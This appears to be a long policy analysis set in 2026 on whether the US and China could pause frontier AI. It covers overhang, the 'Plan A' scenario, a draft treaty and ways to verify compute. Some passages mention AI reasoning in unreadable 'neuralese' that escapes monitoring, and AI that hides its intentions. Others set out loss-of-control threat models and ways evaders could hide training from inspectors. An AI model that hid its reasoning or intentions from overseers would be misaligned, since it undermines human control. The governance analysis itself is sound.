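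### Is a slowdown just containment?

The Chinese response to Amodei's September essay was mostly hostile. On 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance of AI. The experts Qi interviewed went further. They saw no real difference between Amodei, who wanted to slow down, and Johnson, who refused to, and thought both men were trying to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought that American companies had watched Chinese models improve quickly and now wanted their rivals to slow down, but he did not expect any company to slow down itself.

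*美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a commentary by Li Yuhua on the Chinese business site Huxiu, compares the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host planned to have his guest killed. Li expects the United States to invite China into a joint slowdown built on model testing, monitoring of computing power and outside verification. American companies already have standards for all three, and these could become the international standards and limit China's room to catch up. If China declined, the United States could accuse it of shirking its responsibility for AI safety.

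These commentators do not speak for the government, and Global Times has an obvious interest in presenting American motives as selfish. But their suspicion has a basis in Amodei's proposal. He asked for a slower pace, but also for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model. From Beijing, it looks as if the United States is asking China to slow down while trying to pull further ahead itself.

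The containment theory explains Johnson's position less well. A government that wanted to use a joint slowdown to hold China back would presumably propose one, but the Trump administration had "flatly rejected" the companies' calls to slow down, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*.

### The talks of 2026

The two governments began talking about AI safety anyway. After Trump visited China in May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent discussed AI with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Bessent said they covered uncontrolled AI agents and the risk that terrorists or criminals might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

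At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would next meet by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither side had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs from the meeting, although analysts valued the resulting working groups. A week later, Bessent said he would propose a procedure for the two countries to notify each other when something went wrong, and that he thought China would agree.

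Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said both countries should keep AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America reported Bessent's claim that the two countries had also reached an agreement on military decisions, but this did not appear in any written statement.

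None of this limits how fast anyone may train a model, but it could help a future pause, mainly by changing beliefs. If China learned promptly and in detail about an incident like the Hugging Face attack, its leaders would have evidence of the danger that did not come from an American company's essay. But sharing information can also backfire. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that countries may take more risks when they know how far their rivals have got, so a channel for reporting accidents is probably safer than one for comparing progress.

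### Chips as leverage and irritant

American export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. In principle, they help a pause by lengthening the American lead, which gives American companies more time to spend on safety, and by giving the United States something to offer in return for Chinese restraint.

The government tightened the controls again in the autumn. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expected that losing this access completely would double the time between its major models, to a year or more. If that is right, the controls could delay Chinese companies considerably longer than a difference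 of a few percent on a benchmark would suggest.

Export controls also make an agreement harder to reach. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, pressure for tighter controls strained relations around the May summit, as did a White House memorandum accusing Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect further controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Once those companies could make enough good chips of their own, the United States would have little left to withhold or offer. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wider gap between the two countries also raises the level of fear at which the country behind would agree to stop.

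How the United States should use the controls depends on the kind of agreement it wants. Carlsmith contrasts two proposals. In the "entente" that Amodei proposed in 2024, a coalition of democracies would use rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a global regime. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, China and the United States would both join willingly. An entente needs the controls as pressure. For a voluntary treaty, they would be more useful as a concession, and the government would have to be willing to relax them. Carlsmith adds that the more a plan relies on force or the threat of it, the greater the risk of a war between great powers.

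### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and called on all countries to agree that people must stay in control of it. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

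The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Chinese commentators would find it harder to dismiss a British text as an American trap. The compact would not limit training or capabilities, so it would not be a pause, but its disclosure rules could give governments a common body of evidence about what AI systems do when they go wrong. Governments may find it easier to agree on independent checks than on a new institution to carry them out. Johnson, for example, has called for independent auditors in the United States but rejects a transnational agency to regulate AI.

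## Could a pause make AI more dangerous?

Some people who take the danger of AI as seriously as any pause campaigner still fear that a pause would leave the world worse off, even if the United States and China agreed to it. Their most common reason is overhang, a build-up of unused chips or algorithms during a pause, which would allow a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends.

### How an overhang builds up

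In the hardware version, factories keep making chips while a ban stops companies from using them for large training runs. When the ban ends, a company can train a model far larger than any before it, skipping the intermediate models, whose faults might have served as a warning. In the algorithm version, researchers keep finding better methods but cannot apply them at full scale until the pause ends, when they apply several years' worth at once.

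Growth in compute and improvements in algorithms have together been equivalent to ten to thirty times more compute each year. If that trend continued through a two-year ban on large training runs, the first large run afterwards could use the equivalent of roughly 100 to 900 times as much compute as the last one before the ban. The real figure would probably be lower, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train with them, and algorithmic progress would slow too.

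Even if developers caught up completely after a pause, they would only reach the level they would have reached without it. The harm would come from getting there in one step, because the pause would have delayed the intermediate models, which researchers could have studied, without delaying the dangerous model.

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried about temporary bans on large training runs that left companies free to improve algorithms, refine existing models and expand their hardware. Progress after such a ban could be much faster than if there had been no ban, and the international race could be more intense. If a pause also stopped chip production and algorithmic research, companies would have far fewer improvements to use when it ended, but the pause would cost more, and governments would find the limits on research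 hard to enforce.

### Plan A and the speed of an intelligence explosion

*AI 2040*, the most detailed plan for a slowdown, deliberately accepts a large hardware overhang. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario in which governments follow the group's recommendations, which it calls Plan A. In it, the United States and China make a deal to prevent an intelligence explosion, a very fast form of recursive self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that he wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

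Under the deal, both countries move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that the other side can inspect. Companies must publish how they train their models, and a consortium of governments decides which new algorithms are too dangerous to use. AI systems keep improving, mainly through more compute, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the countries stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when the systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They then put millions or billions of these systems to work on alignment in heavily guarded data centres, and allow superintelligence only once that research has succeeded.

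The plan relies on compute because that is probably the safer way to make AI more capable. A very large model can reason in ordinary words, which people and other AI models can monitor. Better algorithms might achieve the same results with "neuralese", reasoning in strings of numbers that nobody can read. But the extra compute would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

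In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly a hundredfold in total. Slower growth adds nearly another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold rise in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion would be about 25 times faster (5²) with 2033's compute than with 2030's, and about 625 times faster (5⁴) with 2040's.

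Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, gave a lower estimate in an August interview with Lawfare. He estimated that the explosion would be about 3 times faster with ten times the compute, and 10 times faster with a hundred times the compute. The table compares the two estimates for an explosion that would have taken a year with the compute of 2030. The last figures for Kokotajlo extend his estimate to 2040.

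| Rise in compute | Speed-up (Davidson) | A year becomes | Speed-up (Kokotajlo) | A year becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 times | 10 weeks | 3 times | 4 months |
| 100 times (2033) | 25 times | 2 weeks | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 625 times | 14 hours | 100 times | 4 days |

The shortest times are hard to believe. A reader commenting on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some experiments take a fixed time however many chips a company has. If these experiments took up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would still last at least five weeks. That is long enough for other countries to notice and respond, but far less time than they would have had in 2030.

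The plan would also create an algorithm overhang. Everyone could read about the forbidden methods, so a government that broke the deal could apply them at once. Davidson thinks this would make the pause unstable, since a government that feared a secret project elsewhere would be tempted to start its own first. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to try.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Let R be the risk of catastrophe with no deal, H the risk if the deal holds and C the risk if it collapses. The deal lowers the total risk as long as its chance of collapsing is below (R − H)/(C − H). As an invented example, suppose the risk is 5% if the deal holds. If the risk is 10% with no deal and 50% after a collapse, the deal lowers the total risk only if its chance of collapsing is below 11%. If those risks are 70% and 90%, the deal lowers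 the total risk even if its chance of collapsing is as high as 76%.

Kokotajlo is closer to the second case. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. Someone that pessimistic about the race would see even a fragile deal as a big improvement.

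### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

Plan A's safeguard against a collapse is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep running. If either side broke the deal, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the data centres, leaving both countries with roughly the compute they had before the deal.

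Davidson doubts that this would work, for three reasons:

- **Detection could be too slow.** If an explosion took only days or weeks, a cheating country might finish it before anyone noticed, or copy its new models to a safe place just before losing its data centres. It could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the inspections.
- **Destruction could be too slow.** The cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. A third power would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up and built some data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.
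- **The other country might decide not to go through with it.** Davidson worries most about this one.

Nuclear deterrence works because each country knows that if it attacks, the other will strike back. Under Plan A, fear of retaliation would also discourage China from punishing an American violation, because the United States would destroy China's data centres in return. To prevent a quick recovery, the strikes would also have to destroy chip factories and much of both countries' robot industries, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

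Destroying the chips would not help China catch up either. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States by 2040. Each country also keeps its pre-deal share of chips in protected storage, and if only those chips survived, China would have a tenth as much compute as the United States. China's leaders would have to accept enormous losses and a worse position in any later race, only because they thought an intelligence explosion was too dangerous. A new leader might not think so, and a few days of hesitation could be too long.

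Davidson suggests that governments could program reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck both economies, and it would give AI systems the kind of power that the deal is meant to keep from them. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. That gap would be serious if the parties disputed whether a violation had happened.

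Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the safeguard was a fail-safe, and that Plan A could go ahead without it, though at greater risk. He thinks that if the deal collapsed, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, which could start a world war. Shutdown switches and exposed sites would at least make the destruction less like an act of war. This is a good reason to include the safeguard, but it assumes that governments would be frightened enough to act, which Davidson doubts. The AI Futures Project counted Davidson's critique among the constructive ones in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

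Davidson proposes freezing the hardware instead. Governments would ban new AI data centres and chip factories, but let capabilities grow slowly through better algorithms. If the deal failed, there would be much less compute to misuse. But developers would face unreadable reasoning sooner, and new algorithms could leak to secret projects. Better security would help, and so would favouring algorithms that work only with a lot of compute.

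Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but would start with a hardware freeze because it is easier to reverse. If algorithms turned out to be the more dangerous route, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take time. Under Plan A, they would have to destroy extremely valuable data centres to change course. This argument is strong for anyone as unsure as Davidson, but weaker for someone who thinks AI with unreadable reasoning is the main danger.

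### Bostrom's list of objections

Overhang is one of about a dozen practical problems with pausing that Bostrom lists in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, separately from his model of how long to wait. Supporters of a pause have given brief answers to most of them. The table lists the main problems and the kinds of pause each applies to.

| Possible harm | Which pauses it applies to | Supporters' answer |
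|---|---|---|
| Other dangers last longer, because advanced AI is not there to reduce them | Any pause | Advanced AI might add to those dangers |
| Opinion polarises, and AI companies unite against safety measures | Any pause, and any serious campaign for one | This is already happening |
| Recession and pessimism make people less cooperative | Pauses that stop a lot of investment | The economy managed without advanced AI before |
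| Society gets less practice with weaker AI | Pauses that stop the release of new models | People would go on using the models they have |
| Overhang | Pauses that leave chip production or research free | A proper pause would stop both |
| Work moves to careless developers or armed forces | Pauses that leave somebody out | A proper pause would cover everyone |
| Enforcement leads to tyranny | Long worldwide pauses | Controls on nuclear material have not done so |
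| The pause never ends | Pauses with no end date or an unreachable safety standard | Governments would lift it once the world agreed to |
| The pause comes too early and discredits later ones | Pauses that start before most people see the danger | This might have been true in 2023, but not in 2026 |

Several of these answers amount to the objection that Bostrom describes failed pauses. He does, and campaigners for a complete worldwide pause can fairly say that nobody asked for one with gaps. But governments rarely adopt a campaigner's proposal unchanged, so someone deciding whether to campaign has to consider the pauses that might result, including bad ones.

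### Who carries on with the work?

Displacement is clearest when only the most careful companies pause. Karnofsky feared that badly designed rules would work as an honour system, in which the people most worried about AI would leave its development to those least worried. Carlsmith notes that a company that drops out can still publish safety research, and would have more staff available to do it. That research would help only if rivals used it, and the company would have less influence over how they used it.

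A pause imposed by law could push work into secret projects, and better algorithms would help those projects catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate is uncertain, and a halving time of 5 to 14 months would give a range of 1.4 to 3.9 years for the project with a tenth of the compute. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on algorithms and they would have less compute for experiments.

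The AI Futures Project is less worried about secret projects. In *Introducing Plan A*, it expects about 1.5% of chips to stay hidden, and thinks a project using them would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. Catching up with a paused leader would be easier, taking about four years at Carlsmith's rate. Under Plan A, the legal projects would also keep improving, which would make them harder to catch than if they had halted completely.

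Exempting national security from a pause would also move research from companies to the military. Governments might stop companies from training stronger models while their own armed forces continued, with less outside scrutiny and a stronger interest in dangerous uses. Including state projects in the pause would address this, but those are the projects that governments would least want foreigners to inspect.

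### Who controls the brakes?

Carlsmith worries most that a pause could backfire by concentrating power. He is less worried about national regulation, because a government could stop an AI project without controlling any AI, just as the American aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft without building any itself. But rival countries have no neutral regulator that they all trust. They might merge their research into one project, or one country might use military superiority to impose the rules on everyone else. In both cases, whoever had the power to stop AI research would also control the most powerful AI.

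Plan A tries to avoid this by keeping many companies in many countries at the frontier and publishing their research. But Forethought points out that China would then nearly catch up in compute and fully catch up in algorithms, so it would be in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed and a race began. Davidson fears this could end with a single global dictator, although he thinks the plan would reduce the danger from misaligned AI by much more than it would increase the danger of dictatorship.

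Others object to the controls themselves. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who called Plan A "a recipe for authoritarianism" and said it violated at least the spirit of the American constitutional rights to free speech and privacy. Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, found the comparison with authoritarian regimes hyperbolic. He replied that Naam was comparing the plan with an unrestricted race in which nothing goes badly wrong. That reply is fair for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, because an unrestricted race could leave one company or government with an army of AI systems that nobody else can check. Naam doubts that superintelligence will come that way, and if he is right, the controls would do too little good to justify their harms.

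Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks the design of the controls matters a great deal. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he prefers controls that let a few powers shut down AI computing for everyone, including themselves, to controls that let them cut off their enemies and keep their own running. Plan A is closer to the first kind, which he counts in its favour.

Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He thought people might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million at the time. The price of computing has halved every two or three years, so even if a ban made chips about ten times more expensive, hardware progress could bring the price back down within roughly a decade. Enforcing the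 pause would then require searching for small machines anywhere in the world and stopping researchers from sharing ideas.

Barnett's argument and the supporters' comparison to nuclear material can both be right. For now, training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which governments can control without watching ordinary people. The danger he describes comes later, which is a reason to keep a pause short or to limit progress in chips as well.

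### A pause that never ends

Barnett guessed that an indefinite pause has a 10% to 50% chance of happening. By "indefinite pause" he meant legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He said governments could cause one by banning advanced AI outright, regulating it so strictly that nobody could build it, or repeatedly extending a temporary halt. As an example of the last, he cited Germany's suspension of nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out.

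He expected governments to extend an AI pause by default, partly because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe when it might be hiding its intentions. He doubted that companies could provide such proof within decades. People who feared for their jobs would also have a reason to keep the pause, whatever safety researchers found.

Overhang makes a pause harder to end. The longer the pause lasts, the bigger the jump in AI capabilities when it ends, so a cautious government would have more reason each year to extend it. But a sudden jump and a permanent loss of AI's benefits cannot both happen in full, because the first requires the pause to end and the second requires it to continue. A critic who is certain of one therefore cannot also count the other against a pause.

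Carlsmith thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence, and suggests clauses that end the rules on a set date unless governments renew them. These clauses protect against a pause continuing through inertia, but they could also end one while the danger remained. Plan A instead lets the final pause continue until alignment is solved. People would lose less under this pause than under the ban Barnett had in mind, because they would already have AI systems as capable as the best human experts. They would lose far more if AI were paused indefinitely at its 2026 level.

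Barnett's conclusion also relied on his view in 2023 that GPT-4 understood and acted on most of human morality, and that there was little evidence for an AI catastrophe. He accepted that a police state would be better if such a catastrophe were clearly imminent. The break-ins of 2026 do not prove that one is, but they have weakened his reasons for thinking that advanced AI would behave well by default.

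### Pausing too early or badly

Karnofsky worried that if governments stopped AI research and no danger appeared, people would say the supporters of a pause had "cried wolf". A successful pause could have the same effect, because nobody would see the disaster it had prevented. Poor regulation could also discredit the idea of a pause, for example if companies spent the time filling in forms instead of making their models safer.

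Supporters of an immediate pause reply that it would make later pauses easier, because governments would have institutions and experience to draw on and people would no longer assume that stopping AI was impossible. They add that waiting until the danger is clearer may mean stopping too late. The US government's intervention against Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests that it can act quickly, but those models already existed, and an international pause on training would take much longer to arrange.

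The Covid-19 pandemic offers evidence for both sides. Mowshowitz uses it as an example of how quickly the unthinkable can become policy once people are frightened enough. But lockdowns became less popular as they went on, and people who have been through them once might not accept them again. A pause on training would disrupt daily life much less than a lockdown, so the backlash might come mainly from investors and AI companies.

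To settle the timing, Buterin proposed that people with different views on AI agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic. Those who expect no such events would give up little by agreeing, and if the events happened, a pause would have more legitimacy. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement, because AI developers have already passed several points that people used to regard as obvious red lines.

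## Could a pause be verified, enforced and ended?

Supporters answer many objections by saying that a proper pause would cover everyone and leave no gaps. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that is the most complete attempt to set out such a pause. They believed it could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then, but conceded that governments did not yet want to.

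### The draft agreement

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where either could block a decision. A technical body would carry out inspections and adjust the limits. The main limits apply to training compute:

| Training run (total operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed only with approved methods, and with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
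| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would start below the amount of computation used to train the frontier models of the time. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but not retrain them on a large scale. The technical body could make exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

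Under the draft's hardware rules, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, although the smallest ones would take until the second year under the draft's own timetable. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would have continuous access to the facilities, with cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. Inspectors would also track each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, and a factory where this was impossible would have to stop making AI chips.

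Under the draft, a country that suspected a secret site could ask for a "challenge inspection". The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have satellites and spies, but the two countries most able to cheat would be the hardest to inspect. The draft also gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres, where a government would probably put a secret project.

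The limits on research cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and faster AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would enforce these limits by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

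They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years. The draft therefore aims to stop countries that do not sign as well. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. If a country still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise and might retaliate. The threat would be least credible against a country with nuclear weapons.

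A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This is probably the least realistic clause, because a government that thought its vital interests required it to leave would have strong reasons to keep the chips.

Scher and colleagues concede that under a pause the world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse in this respect because a handful of people at one company might end up controlling a superintelligence.

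### How far could 16 chips get?

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so it matters what someone could train on them. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. Then 16 of them perform

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

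Sixteen chips would take about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate two years, because they assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format that runs twice as fast. Either way, few people would wait that long for a model slightly below the frontier of 2025. The ban on retraining existing models is easier to break, because the same chips would reach 10²³ operations in six months, or in about ten weeks under Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

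Larger hidden clusters are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an agreement and examines how small a site inspectors could detect. The next table combines its findings with the calculation above, assuming 40% utilization. The table includes a limit of 10²⁷ operations because two of the other proposals (Aguirre's, and that of Miotti and colleagues) would start their bans there.

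| Chips (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years | Unmonitored under the draft |
| 100 | 10 months | 800 years | Very hard: it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years | Hard: its cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Usually visible to satellites, unless someone hides it |
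| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months | Difficult to hide |

A low limit is safer if inspectors can enforce it, but they might well miss a hidden site that could exceed it within a month. A limit of 10²⁷ is much easier to enforce, because only an enormous secret site could exceed it in less than a year. However, it is higher than the largest training runs of 2025, so developers could still have trained larger models than any that existed then. The "pause button" paper, discussed below, proposes 10²⁵, which a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about ten months to reach.

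### Why chips are the main lever, and where they fail

Governments can track chips more easily than ideas, because chips can be counted, are expensive, and can be made by very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments could keep track of new chips, control those in known facilities and, in the worst case, stop production or cut the power.

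Chips that companies have already sold are harder to control. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch used public records and satellite images to locate facilities with about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. In another test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but they would also face governments trying to hide chips.

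Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years of unrestricted research, 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks, rather than the five years it would have taken them at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The same group estimates that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, though Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

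Small research projects are the hardest to detect. A few people working on a new approach to AI might need only ordinary computers, which neither satellites nor chip registers would reveal. Inspectors would have to depend on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and could never be sure they had found every project.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers could get around the draft's 16-chip limit by spreading training over many small sites, and recommends limits on chip memory, a chip registry and whistleblower programmes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of chip controls, discusses a more radical objection from Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governments could control it only by controlling computing in general. The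 review warns that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. That is a serious problem for a prohibition meant to last decades, but a much smaller one for a pause of two or three years, because the largest models would still need huge data centres during that time.

The draft's most dated assumption is Scher and colleagues' judgement, made in August 2025, that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. On that assumption, inspectors would mainly have to tell training apart from ordinary use, which is fairly easy because training moves far more data between chips. In arguing for an early stop, they warned that if developers trained a model able to do much of AI research, governments would also need to control its use, through more intrusive checks. If Amodei is right that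 recursive self-improvement has already begun, a treaty that let companies run their present models freely would leave a large part of AI research untouched. Interviews with human researchers would reveal little about work that AI agents do on permitted chips. A treaty written today would need something like the "freeze" described earlier, which would bar the most capable models from AI research, and inspectors would need a way to see what those models were being asked to do.

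### Which checks are ready?

In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, proposed a "Compute Pause Button". It reviewed ways to build limits into chips so that a pause would depend less on inspectors. Its co-authors were mostly independent researchers, but some were from PauseAI and a group called Think Safe AI.

| Control | How it works | Research still needed in 2025 | Main weakness |
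|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops after a set amount of work unless a regulator renews its licence | Up to a year | Skilled users could tamper with the software |
| Limits on connections | Chips cannot exchange data fast enough to work as a large cluster | Less than a year | Distributed training needs less data exchange |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt a new model, so nobody can release it without permission | 1–5 years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |
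| Tamper-proof caps | A sealed monitor counts a chip's operations and stops it at the limit | Several years | Users could split a large run into smaller ones |

The controls that could be ready soonest are the easiest to defeat. Offline licensing could reach existing chips through a software update, but an owner could refuse the update or try to forge a licence. The secure versions need new or modified chips. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the secure versions in the year before they wrote, and expected them to take another two to five years.

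In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still considered the technical solutions unfinished, but they thought governments could control known chips with today's methods, because on-site inspectors can always have the power cut. Better technology would mainly make a pause cheaper and less intrusive, since companies could keep running permitted models without foreign officials in their data centres. Their comparison covers only technical feasibility, not how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement or what would happen after an inspector found a violation.

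Some of the newest work tries to reduce how much trust rivals would need. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Inspectors could use this record as evidence of what the chips had done, but would need other methods to show that the work was allowed.

Governments can test other checks before they agree on any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls as a trial. Officials could inspect foreign data centres by video, compare a buyer's declared use of its chips with its line of business, or demand at short notice that a buyer return randomly chosen chips. A buyer who had passed the chips on would struggle to comply. The trial would show how well the checks work against smugglers and dishonest companies, but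 a government hiding its own project would have far more resources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that evaders could also use published verification methods as a guide.

### What the withdrawal of two models showed

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order issued the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

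The episode is good evidence that the US government can use existing law to act against a leading AI company within days, and that the company will obey. Before June, opponents of a pause could reasonably have doubted both.

The withdrawal is much weaker evidence about stopping research. When a company withdraws a product, its customers notice at once, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has stopped a training run. Officials knew which two models they wanted withdrawn, but to halt research they would have to find every relevant project, including unannounced ones. Like any ban on release, the order did not itself stop the developer from training its next model. The withdrawal also lasted only 19 days, too short to show much about whether a company and its investors would tolerate years of restrictions.

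A ban on research would also need a firmer legal basis. Scher and colleagues point out that American export law already treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. American law also makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private researcher, produces it. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates the constitutional right to free speech, and a similar rule for AI algorithms would affect far more people.

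### What would end a pause?

Scher and colleagues set no end date. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree on methods that work, governments can prevent misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored project exists to continue development. Political leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Either the United States or China could block the lifting of restrictions alone, and each extra condition gives them another reason to do so.

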